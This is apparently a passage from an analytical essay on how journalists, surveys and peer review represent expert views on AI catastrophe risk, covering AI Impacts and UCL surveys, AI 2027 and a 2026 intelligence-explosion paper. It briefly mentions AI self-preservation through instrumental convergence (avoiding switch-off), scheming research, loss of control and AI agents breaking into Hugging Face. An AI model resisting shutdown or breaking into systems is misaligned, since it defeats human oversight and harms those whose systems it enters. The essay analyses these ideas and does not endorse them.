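In the last row, which Petersen and colleagues call the most relevant, the scientists appear in 38% more media articles than the contrarians. But these scientists had published 3.8 times as many papers and received 7.6 times as many citations. Relative to their scientific record, the contrarians got far more attention, averaging 15.4 media articles per research paper, compared with about 1 for the scientists.

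The way the team chose the groups partly explains this. It took the contrarians from speakers at Heartland Institute conferences, people who wrote a report meant to rival the IPCC's, and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. People tend to get onto such lists by being publicly active. The team chose the scientists for their citations. In their *Addendum*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) acknowledged that it would be "tautological" to present the contrarians' greater visibility, or the scientists' greater authority, as a discovery. They based their case on looking at visibility and authority together, but the choice of groups affects that comparison too.

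Comparing equal-sized groups drawn from populations of very different sizes can also mislead. Suppose there are 400 contrarians and 10,000 climate scientists, and the press prints nine quotations from scientists for every one from a contrarian. The average contrarian would still be quoted nearly three times as often as the average scientist, although nobody reading the coverage would think the field was evenly split.

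A mention is also not necessarily an endorsement, since most of the counts include any article that names a person, even to debunk their claims. The team examined 2,256 articles from six large outlets in more detail and found that only about 7% named members of both groups (12% in the *Wall Street Journal*). The true share of articles that included both sides is probably higher, since articles could quote people who were on neither list.

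In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) read 636 news stories about global warming, published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers, to find out whether reporters treated two sides as equal. Of the 340 that dealt with the human contribution to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural changes explained everything. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. About 6% gave only the view that people were contributing, and 6% emphasised doubts about it.

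The Boykoffs compared the coverage with the IPCC's reports and found a statistically significant gap in every year from 1990, when the first report appeared, but not in 1988 or 1989. They attributed the gap to reporters' habit of quoting someone on each side because they rarely have the time or training to check a scientific claim. An earlier study had called this habit "a surrogate for validity checks". Koehler's experiments show that it can make a nearly unanimous field look divided.

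Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepted that newspapers had given false balance to climate science, but criticised the Boykoffs' paper for mixing science with policy by treating mandatory and immediate action as part of the scientific consensus. Scientists can agree on how much carbon dioxide warms the planet and still disagree about whether to tax carbon, which depends partly on values.

The Boykoffs' study would be harder to repeat for AI. There is no agreed picture of expert opinion to compare the coverage with, so a researcher couldn't tell whether articles that gave alarmed and dismissive experts equal room were fair. Those two categories would also leave out critics who focus on present harms, such as Bender and Gebru.

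Researchers can more easily count where the sources in AI coverage work. In a study of British coverage from 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that about a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. The count doesn't show whether those sources were worried, and the coverage is now old. But if the pattern persists, readers hear disproportionately from people with a financial stake in AI, whichever side they take.

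### Balance when experts disagree

Some newsrooms have responded to false balance with explicit rules. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need to include people who deny climate change outright in order to be impartial, just as they wouldn't invite someone to dispute the score of a finished football match. The guidance still allowed sceptics to take part in debates about how fast and how severely the climate will change, and about what governments should do.

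The second part of the BBC's climate rule is more relevant to AI than the better-remembered football comparison. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question about how fast and how severe future changes will be, and whether to slow its development is a policy question. By the BBC's reasoning, both are open to debate. An editor who cited the rule to keep either LeCun or Hinton off the air would be misapplying it.

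The rule does apply to the parts of the dispute that people can check. The Hugging Face break-in happened, and a programme doesn't need to invite a guest who denies it. Experts disagree about what the break-in implies for more capable systems, so a reporter should include both LeCun's explanation and the alarmed experts' reply. Inkstain recommended much the same for climate coverage, with less room for dispute the stronger the agreement is.

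Reporters can also cover the open questions fairly without giving each side equal time. They can say that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk, give each speaker's relevant expertise and employer, and include someone who is undecided. They can also make clear whether two guests disagree about the danger or only about the remedy. This takes longer than booking one speaker from each side, which is one reason the older practice continues.

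## Surveys of AI researchers and the claim that alarm is a fringe view

Surveys are the best available test of the claim that only a fringe of AI researchers take AI catastrophe seriously, because, unlike signature lists, they can reach researchers who have taken no public stand.

The best-known version of the claim came from Sara Hooker, then head of the research non-profit Cohere for AI. The day after the 2023 extinction statement appeared, she told VentureBeat that public debate treated catastrophe as the dominant view of AI. She said it had been a "fringe topic" at that May's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning meeting, where the few researchers who raised it said they felt marginalised. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, told the same reporter that most AI researchers outside deep learning, the branch that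 produced today's chatbots, thought industry and the press were overreacting.

Hooker was describing what people talked about at one conference. In May 2026 a speaker on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 made the much stronger claim that there is a "scientific consensus that this actually is cuckoo". A topic can be missing from a conference even if most attendees think it matters, so evidence for Hooker's remark isn't evidence for the speaker's claim. Hooker's 2026 call for a discussion anchored to evidence is a complaint about the case for alarm, not about how many researchers accept it.

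### What probability do researchers give?

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to everyone it could find who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader Katja Grace, gives the wording of the main questions. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked about the same outcome within 100 years, and the third about the same outcome as a result of people being unable to control advanced AI.

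The median answer was 5% for the general and 100-year versions and 10% for the version about control. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Different people answered each version, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

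AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. The median answer to the general question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

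The median on the general question had doubled in about a year, but opinion probably moved less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their minds. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents had already given 10% or more, depending on the version, according to figures in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. (The passage it quotes says "greater than 10 percent", but if 51.4% had gone above 10%, the median for that version would have been above 10% too.)

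The surveys also found optimism among researchers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average, respondents gave a 52% chance to good or extremely good effects and 9% to extremely bad ones such as extinction. In the 2024 round, 34% said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 29% if it continued at its current speed and 34% if it progressed more slowly.

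### How one field produces both 3% and 78%

In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, 71% of whom had doctorates, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that they wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices represented researchers' opinions.

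One of their questions was "What worries you most about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam describes sorting the answers into topics by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, behind hype about AI at 5.1%.

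The 3.4% figure depends partly on how Karanam defined the categories. The alignment and control category holds 4.0% of answers and human disempowerment holds 1.0%, and both overlap with what other surveys call catastrophe. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, still a small minority, because one answer could fall under several topics.

Karanam's subtitle answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because the team asked what worried people most, and people can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. Most people who insure a house against fire would probably name something else, such as the mortgage, as their biggest worry about the house. Karanam does concede that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

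The latest AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern within a single sample. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, but more respondents were worried about nearer dangers. Portfolio reports that 83% considered the spread of false information a cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The UCL and AI Impacts results therefore don't contradict each other.

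The 78% comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 experts. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. In the abstract, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but the figure in the results section is 77%. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers from the fellowship in which Field ran the project. Even if all of them agreed, about three-quarters of the other respondents did too.

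But the statement is easy to accept. It doesn't mention extinction or a probability, and someone can agree with it just because they think engineers should consider what might go wrong. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If 77% accepted the first statement and 43% the second, at least 20% must have accepted both. These respondents could think that the danger is exaggerated but that somebody should still work on it.

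The word "catastrophe" also covers very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts gave their judgements over three rounds. They thought that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of $100 billion, which a single large hurricane can cause, was enough to count as catastrophic, so these estimates sound far more alarming than anything from AI Impacts while including much milder events.

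### Do the experts know the argument?

Field also tested whether respondents knew some central ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. This is the idea behind Hinton's warning about unintended subgoals.

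Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. So more than 21% had at least heard of it.

People who knew the term better were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation is only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample both knew the vocabulary and worried more. Half the respondents also expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, so some evidently accepted much of the idea without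 knowing the term.

Still, the result suggests that many people with good credentials in machine learning may never have examined the argument for AI catastrophe closely.

### Objections to the AI Impacts questions

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American scientific society, to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts.

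That objection applies to the question about long-run effects, but not to the three extinction questions, which don't include the assumption. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome on the long-run question was 5%, the same as the median on the general extinction question, so the assumption can't explain much of the result.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. He thought such vague ideas drew attention away from more urgent problems. Grace replied that the survey needn't be the only source of information about AI, but that at least one survey should ask researchers whether they believe the risk is real. She has since pointed out that half of the 2023 respondents answered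 questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

Grace does accept part of van Erven's point. In the *FAQ* she writes that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents have in mind, because the questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Some respondents' written comments were about other dangers. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore went beyond what the survey asked.

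Dietterich also doubted that respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, and notes that the answers differ so widely that most must be quite inaccurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 100%. Grace defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future anyway, and that people had often asserted that nobody in AI was worried. The second is the stronger defence here, because a survey can show how many people hold a view even if the view is wrong.

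A harder problem is whether people who answer 5% believe the probability is 5%. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording, a difference about as large as the gap between Hinton's estimate and Ng's.

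Grace replies that somebody who thinks the risk is one in a million would answer 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave much higher numbers, which are hard to interpret as attempts to express a tiny probability. She also says she knows of only one experiment that has found the effect. These are reasonable answers, but the experiment is a good reason not to make much of the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that changing the wording of expert surveys substantially changes the results.

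### The people who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 never replied. Half of those who did reply gave a probability of at least 5%. The share of everyone contacted who would give at least 5% could therefore be anywhere from about 7.5%, if none of the nonrespondents would, to about 92.5%, if all of them would.

The same arithmetic works for the other surveys. The UCL response rate comes from AI Impacts, which considers its own methods better than UCL's.

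| Survey | Response rate | Answer | Share of respondents | Possible share of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 15% | At least a 5% chance of extinction or similar | 50% | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 10% | At least a 10% chance | 51% | 5% to 95% |
| UCL, 2024 | 4% | Existential risk among chief worries | 3.4% | 0.1% to 96% |
| Field | 10% | Technical researchers should be concerned | 77% | 8% to 98% |

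These ranges show that the replies alone prove very little. But the extremes are implausible, because they require the people who answered to be nothing like the people who didn't. If only 10% of the researchers invited in 2023 would have given a probability of 5% or more, 75% of that group must have replied to make up half of the replies, compared with about 8% of everyone else. Worried researchers would have to be nine times as likely to reply. If the true share were 25%, they would have to be three times as likely.

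A ninefold difference is hard to believe. The invitation said the survey was about the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The differences in response rate that AI Impacts could measure were much smaller. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate, and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%. The women who answered expected less extreme outcomes, while the Asian-educated respondents gave higher probabilities of extinction, so these two groups' lower response rates also bias the results in opposite directions. The journal paper on the 2023 survey, which Korzekwa co-wrote, reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

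Dietterich's refusal is an example of the bias that critics suspect, but few people can have done what he did. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which would be roughly 490 people in 2023. If all of them would have given less than 5%, the share giving 5% or more falls from 50% of respondents to about 43% of everyone who saw the questions. People who gave up halfway can't have changed the result much either, because about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end.

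Grace's most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm, and their median estimate was also 5%. This answers the charge of bias well, but it also supports Dietterich, since many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question.

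Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, raised a different problem with who takes part. She told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, where many critics of AI's present harms publish. She also ignored her own invitation, because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her, and suspected that the survey attracts junior people who get less email. AI Impacts itself thinks the survey reaches too few staff of the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. A higher response rate would not fix either gap in the invitation list.

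### Opinion since 2024

All the large surveys are now old. UCL and AI Impacts collected their latest answers in 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A smaller, more recent poll by the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Asked whether a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

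With 103 respondents, chance alone could move these percentages by nine or ten points in either direction, even if Cybernews had picked people at random. The poll also asked about a "major risk", which could mean much less than extinction. It gives no sign that worry has faded since 2024, but it can't show how much worry has grown.

### What "fringe" can still mean

The surveys rule out the claim that alarm is a fringe view, if "fringe" means that only a handful of cranks take AI catastrophe seriously. In the 2023 survey, nearly 1,400 people who had published in leading venues gave it a probability of 5% or more, and that count would stand even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the danger imaginary. There could still be a scientific consensus against the idea, but only if the researchers who didn't answer differed from those who did to an extent for which the surveys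 contain no evidence.

Other versions of the claim are consistent with the surveys. Few researchers worry most about AI catastrophe, at least as UCL measured it in 2024. Confidence that catastrophe is coming also seems uncommon, since only about a quarter of respondents in the latest AI Impacts round put the chance at 25% or higher. The median of 10% doesn't support experts who say that extinction is practically certain or those who say that the risk is practically zero. Researchers are also divided over slowing AI down, and someone who puts the risk at 10% may still oppose a halt because they expect the benefits to outweigh it.

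Giving a probability in a survey is also different from expressing alarm publicly as an expert. Hooker's account of researchers who felt marginalised fits what Caviola and colleagues found about the fear of seeming alarmist. Researchers may find it easier to talk privately. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

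Hooker's original remark may therefore have been accurate. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Half the audience at a conference could put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more while hardly anyone gave a talk about it, which would be consistent with both her observation and the surveys.

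## Field studies of where AI catastrophe research is published and reviewed

Anderson counts it against scientists if they avoid refereed journals or go to the press before other experts have examined their work. Critics make a similar complaint about research on AI catastrophe, much of which first appears on preprint servers, company websites and discussion forums. How much this should worry a reader depends on what referees would have checked and on where other AI researchers publish.

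### What referees check

A journal editor usually sends a paper to two or three specialists, who read it for free and advise on whether to publish. They judge whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the work is new. They seldom rerun experiments or go through raw data, so they can miss fraud and coding errors. If the paper is a forecast, they can check that its assumptions are plausible and its calculations are correct, but they can't know whether it will come true.

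Referees also tend to come from the authors' own community. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, the blogger dynomight (2025) argues that each community settles on its own, somewhat arbitrary idea of what counts as an error, and that outsiders who object don't do the reviewing. dynomight says refereed papers contain 10 to 100 times as many mistakes as people generally realise. That figure is a guess, but the argument about shared blind spots doesn't depend on it.

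Machine-learning researchers mostly submit their papers to conferences, which referee them faster than journals do, and post a preprint without waiting for the decision. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, complains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. By the time a conference meets, most people in the field have already seen its important papers. The refereeing can also be bad. Overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT often enough that ICML, a leading conference, has condemned the practice.

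If a machine learning paper hasn't passed peer review, that should count against it only a little, and less than it would in medicine. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of sound medical papers and 40% of unsound ones have passed peer review by the time people discuss them. Learning that a paper hasn't passed should then cut the odds that it is sound to a twelfth of what they were (5% ÷ 60%). If the figures for machine learning are 50% and 20%, the odds fall only to five-eighths of what they were (50% ÷ 80%).

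### What reaches refereed venues

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed peer-reviewed research on AI safety. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined AI terms with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and they followed up 11 influential papers to find others. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383 and sorted these into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because some of its training images are mislabelled. The least common was undesirable behaviour, the type closest to AI catastrophe, which includes research on whether an agent would let people correct it and what it would do if it could rewrite its own code.

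Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than the argument about extinction and continues a long tradition of safety engineering. Their evidence supports this for refereed work. But "robust" is a common word in machine learning, so the search was bound to turn up a lot of research on ordinary reliability. The review also left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where many safety researchers discuss their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this and ask readers to interpret the results with caution. The review doesn't prove that serious researchers ignore AI catastrophe, because it largely excluded the places where they would be most likely to write about it.

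Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. The yearly number rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both. Many safety papers therefore appear at refereed conferences, although they also cover much more than AI catastrophe.

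They mainly studied who works with whom. Among researchers who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same category. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two groups. However, 51% of these researchers had used terms from both lists, so the groups may be less sharply divided than they appear from the collaboration figures.

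Roytburg and Miller didn't study referees, but conferences generally match papers to referees by topic. Critics like Bender or Gebru therefore probably seldom review papers about losing control of AI, and researchers who work on loss of control probably seldom review papers on algorithmic discrimination. If so, refereeing does little to test the assumptions each group shares.

### Forums, prizes and reputation

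Both of those studies mostly cover peer-reviewed research. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues took a wider view in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in the online journal *First Monday*. They describe people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come partly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The researchers examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

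They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The people who taught her about the danger could then also judge her work on it. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement with her would add little evidence.

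Ahmed is a critic of the field. According to the description of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community sustains itself by constantly renewing its sense of urgency. She and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their paper can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that safety researchers are only slightly more likely than ethics researchers to keep to their own group.

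Reputation partly replaces peer review in this field. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum must gain "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer reports that working on the subject professionally isn't enough. This trust saves time and may be well founded, but outsiders can't check it.

Insularity can also harm the research itself. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. Other researchers have compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. They worry that a small, close-knit group of authors who already expect AI to go rogue will read too much into its behaviour. These concerns are a reason to want outside checks, but they don't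 show that any particular result is wrong.

Safety researchers reply that universities didn't want them. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Referees with that attitude might well have rejected good papers. Also, someone who expects AGI within two years won't want to spend much of that time on a journal submission.

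The reply was stronger ten years ago than it is now. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three reasons, none involving hostile referees, for avoiding the usual venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

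AI companies also review papers before release. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who did this, and said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. A former researcher there said it was much easier to make claims about how good AI would be than about its dangers. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but if they are accurate, OpenAI's published research may make its staff look less worried than they are.

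### Should AI 2027 have gone to a journal?

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors released *AI 2027* on their own website. It combined a short story about the near future with forecasts that AGI could plausibly arrive in 2027. It drew many responses, but they were mostly general until 19 June, when the blogger titotal (2025) examined the modelling in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

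Much of the critique concerned the growth in AI systems' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The forecast gave weight to the possibility that this growth is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Any number of doublings then takes less than 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within five years, wherever it starts. If it instead doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in the same period. The choice of curve can therefore determine much of the forecast before anyone looks at the data. *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely admiring response to titotal, says that its author already distrusted this curve and had cut its probability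 to about zero when trying the team's code, but had missed several of the other problems titotal found.

Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, called the critique excellent and took it as a reason the team should have submitted *AI 2027* to a journal. An editor could have sought this kind of scrutiny before release, from people the authors hadn't chosen, and could have required changes. Instead, the forecast was public for more than two months before the critique appeared, and many of its readers probably never saw the critique. Most readers couldn't have checked the modelling themselves, and the forecast's long technical supplements looked authoritative.

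The team replied that a flawed model can still be the least bad one available. Publishing it showed readers where the dates came from, gave other forecasters something to build on and allowed people like titotal to find the flaws. The team had also circulated drafts widely before release. This is a form of review, but the team chose the readers and decided which comments to act on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the critique's substance. But he thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data, and he objected to the word "bad" in the title.

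dynomight, who took no position on the technical dispute, thought that this exchange was roughly what peer review ought to be. Someone posts an idea, a stranger finds mistakes, the author accepts some of the criticism and explains why the rest is wrong, and anybody can follow the argument. The record partly bears this out. Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared. He had also released a revised model on 8 June, which titotal said dealt with some of the objections but left most of them standing.

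One of dynomight's readers pointed out a weakness in this argument. Machine learning already relies heavily on open criticism, the reader said, and seems to work worse than the rest of computer science because critics concentrate on famous papers. Nobody writes a long post about a paper that barely got into a specialist conference, whereas peer review forces at least a few experts to read it. *AI 2027* received something like a referee's report because it was famous, and the same errors could have gone uncorrected in an obscure forecast.

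Cowen was right that the forecast needed this scrutiny before the public saw it. But a journal wouldn't necessarily have found a referee as thorough as titotal, and referees' reports often stay private. The team has also kept revising its dates in public. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update whose title describes the intelligence explosion as now likely to happen in 2027 after all. Readers will soon be able to compare the forecast with events, which is the kind of evidence Goldman valued most.

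### A code for safety claims

In July 2026 Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, proposed rules for work that gets less attention. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety researchers need stricter standards than the rest of AI because they have to show that a system won't do something, however hard anyone pushes it. A score of 99.9% is excellent on an ordinary test, but for safety the important cases are the 0.1% that failed. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie offers this only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate such a figure. The lack of such a record is also a problem for Ng's comparison between AI and aircraft.

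The proposed code, ECAISA, has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories would score papers on a three-level scale. Because some details could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, the code sets out four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about dangerous information. It also includes seven safeguards against gaming the scores. A good score would certify only that other people can examine the evidence for a claim about an AI system, not that the system is safe.

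Navaie planned a study of at least 30 papers to find out how far current work falls short, and has reported a pilot with ten.

| Practice | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 |

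Navaie scored all ten papers alone. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite independent verification could be as high as 28%, but he argues that even then the practice wouldn't be common. That is fair, but other researchers usually repeat a study after its publication, so most new papers in any field would fail this test. The pilot also included no mainstream AI papers for comparison. Its results therefore fit the complaint that obscure work gets little scrutiny, but they don't show that safety research is worse than research in neighbouring fields. Nine of the ten papers discussed uncertainty, which is to the field's credit, though Navaie set a low bar for it.

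In a separate test on eight papers, agreement on the code's scores was 0.79, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the scoring is fairly consistent. The score is a valid marker only if papers with high scores turn out to be more reliable, and later research would have to test that.

### The intelligence explosion paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, released *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They argue that AI could soon speed up its own development, making years of progress in months or less. They warn that people might then lose control of AI, which in the extreme case could lead to human extinction.

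The central argument depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further advance is harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed the work, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They also concede that a shortage of computing power might prevent this acceleration altogether if experiments have to grow as fast as the largest models.

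The paper was released as a working paper, apparently without peer review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites it as number 2/2026 in the Frontier AI Working Paper Series of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy (CASP). GovAI's own page, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, gives the release date but names no journal. The acknowledgements thank four researchers and many GovAI staff for feedback and conversations, but no referees. The four are specialists, but the paper cites work that each of them co-wrote, including the source of the estimates of *r*, so an editor might have looked for a more independent reviewer.

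The authors could probably have found a journal for the paper, since Hinton, Bengio and others had published a warning about extreme AI risks in *Science* in 2024. But the paper draws on company reports from the month it appeared, and no journal could have refereed it that fast. The authors may still submit it to one.

News outlets described the paper differently. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* called it a working paper and noted that Anthropic's observations about its own research don't independently confirm the argument. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) called it a study from a University of Cambridge programme. The headline of Olson's Axios story, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026), published the same day, attributed the warning to "AI pioneers". Readers who don't notice whether a paper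 has been refereed would have judged this one mainly by the names of its authors and the university.

Referees could have questioned the estimates of *r* and asked whether three areas of AI can represent the whole field. One of the paper's most striking figures comes from Anthropic, which reports that AI now completes 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Referees couldn't have verified that figure because the records are inside the company. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form and letting independent auditors work inside some companies.

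## Official scientific assessments of AI risk

Peer reviewers vet one paper at a time, while an assessment body reviews existing research across a whole field. It is an officially mandated panel that tells non-experts what researchers know, dispute and don't know. AI has two such bodies, the team behind the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both are new. The obvious comparison is the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, which published its first report in 1990.

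### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. It turns published studies into a report in five steps.

1. Governments approve an outline. Some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", according to *Governmental Approval*, partly because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of warming.
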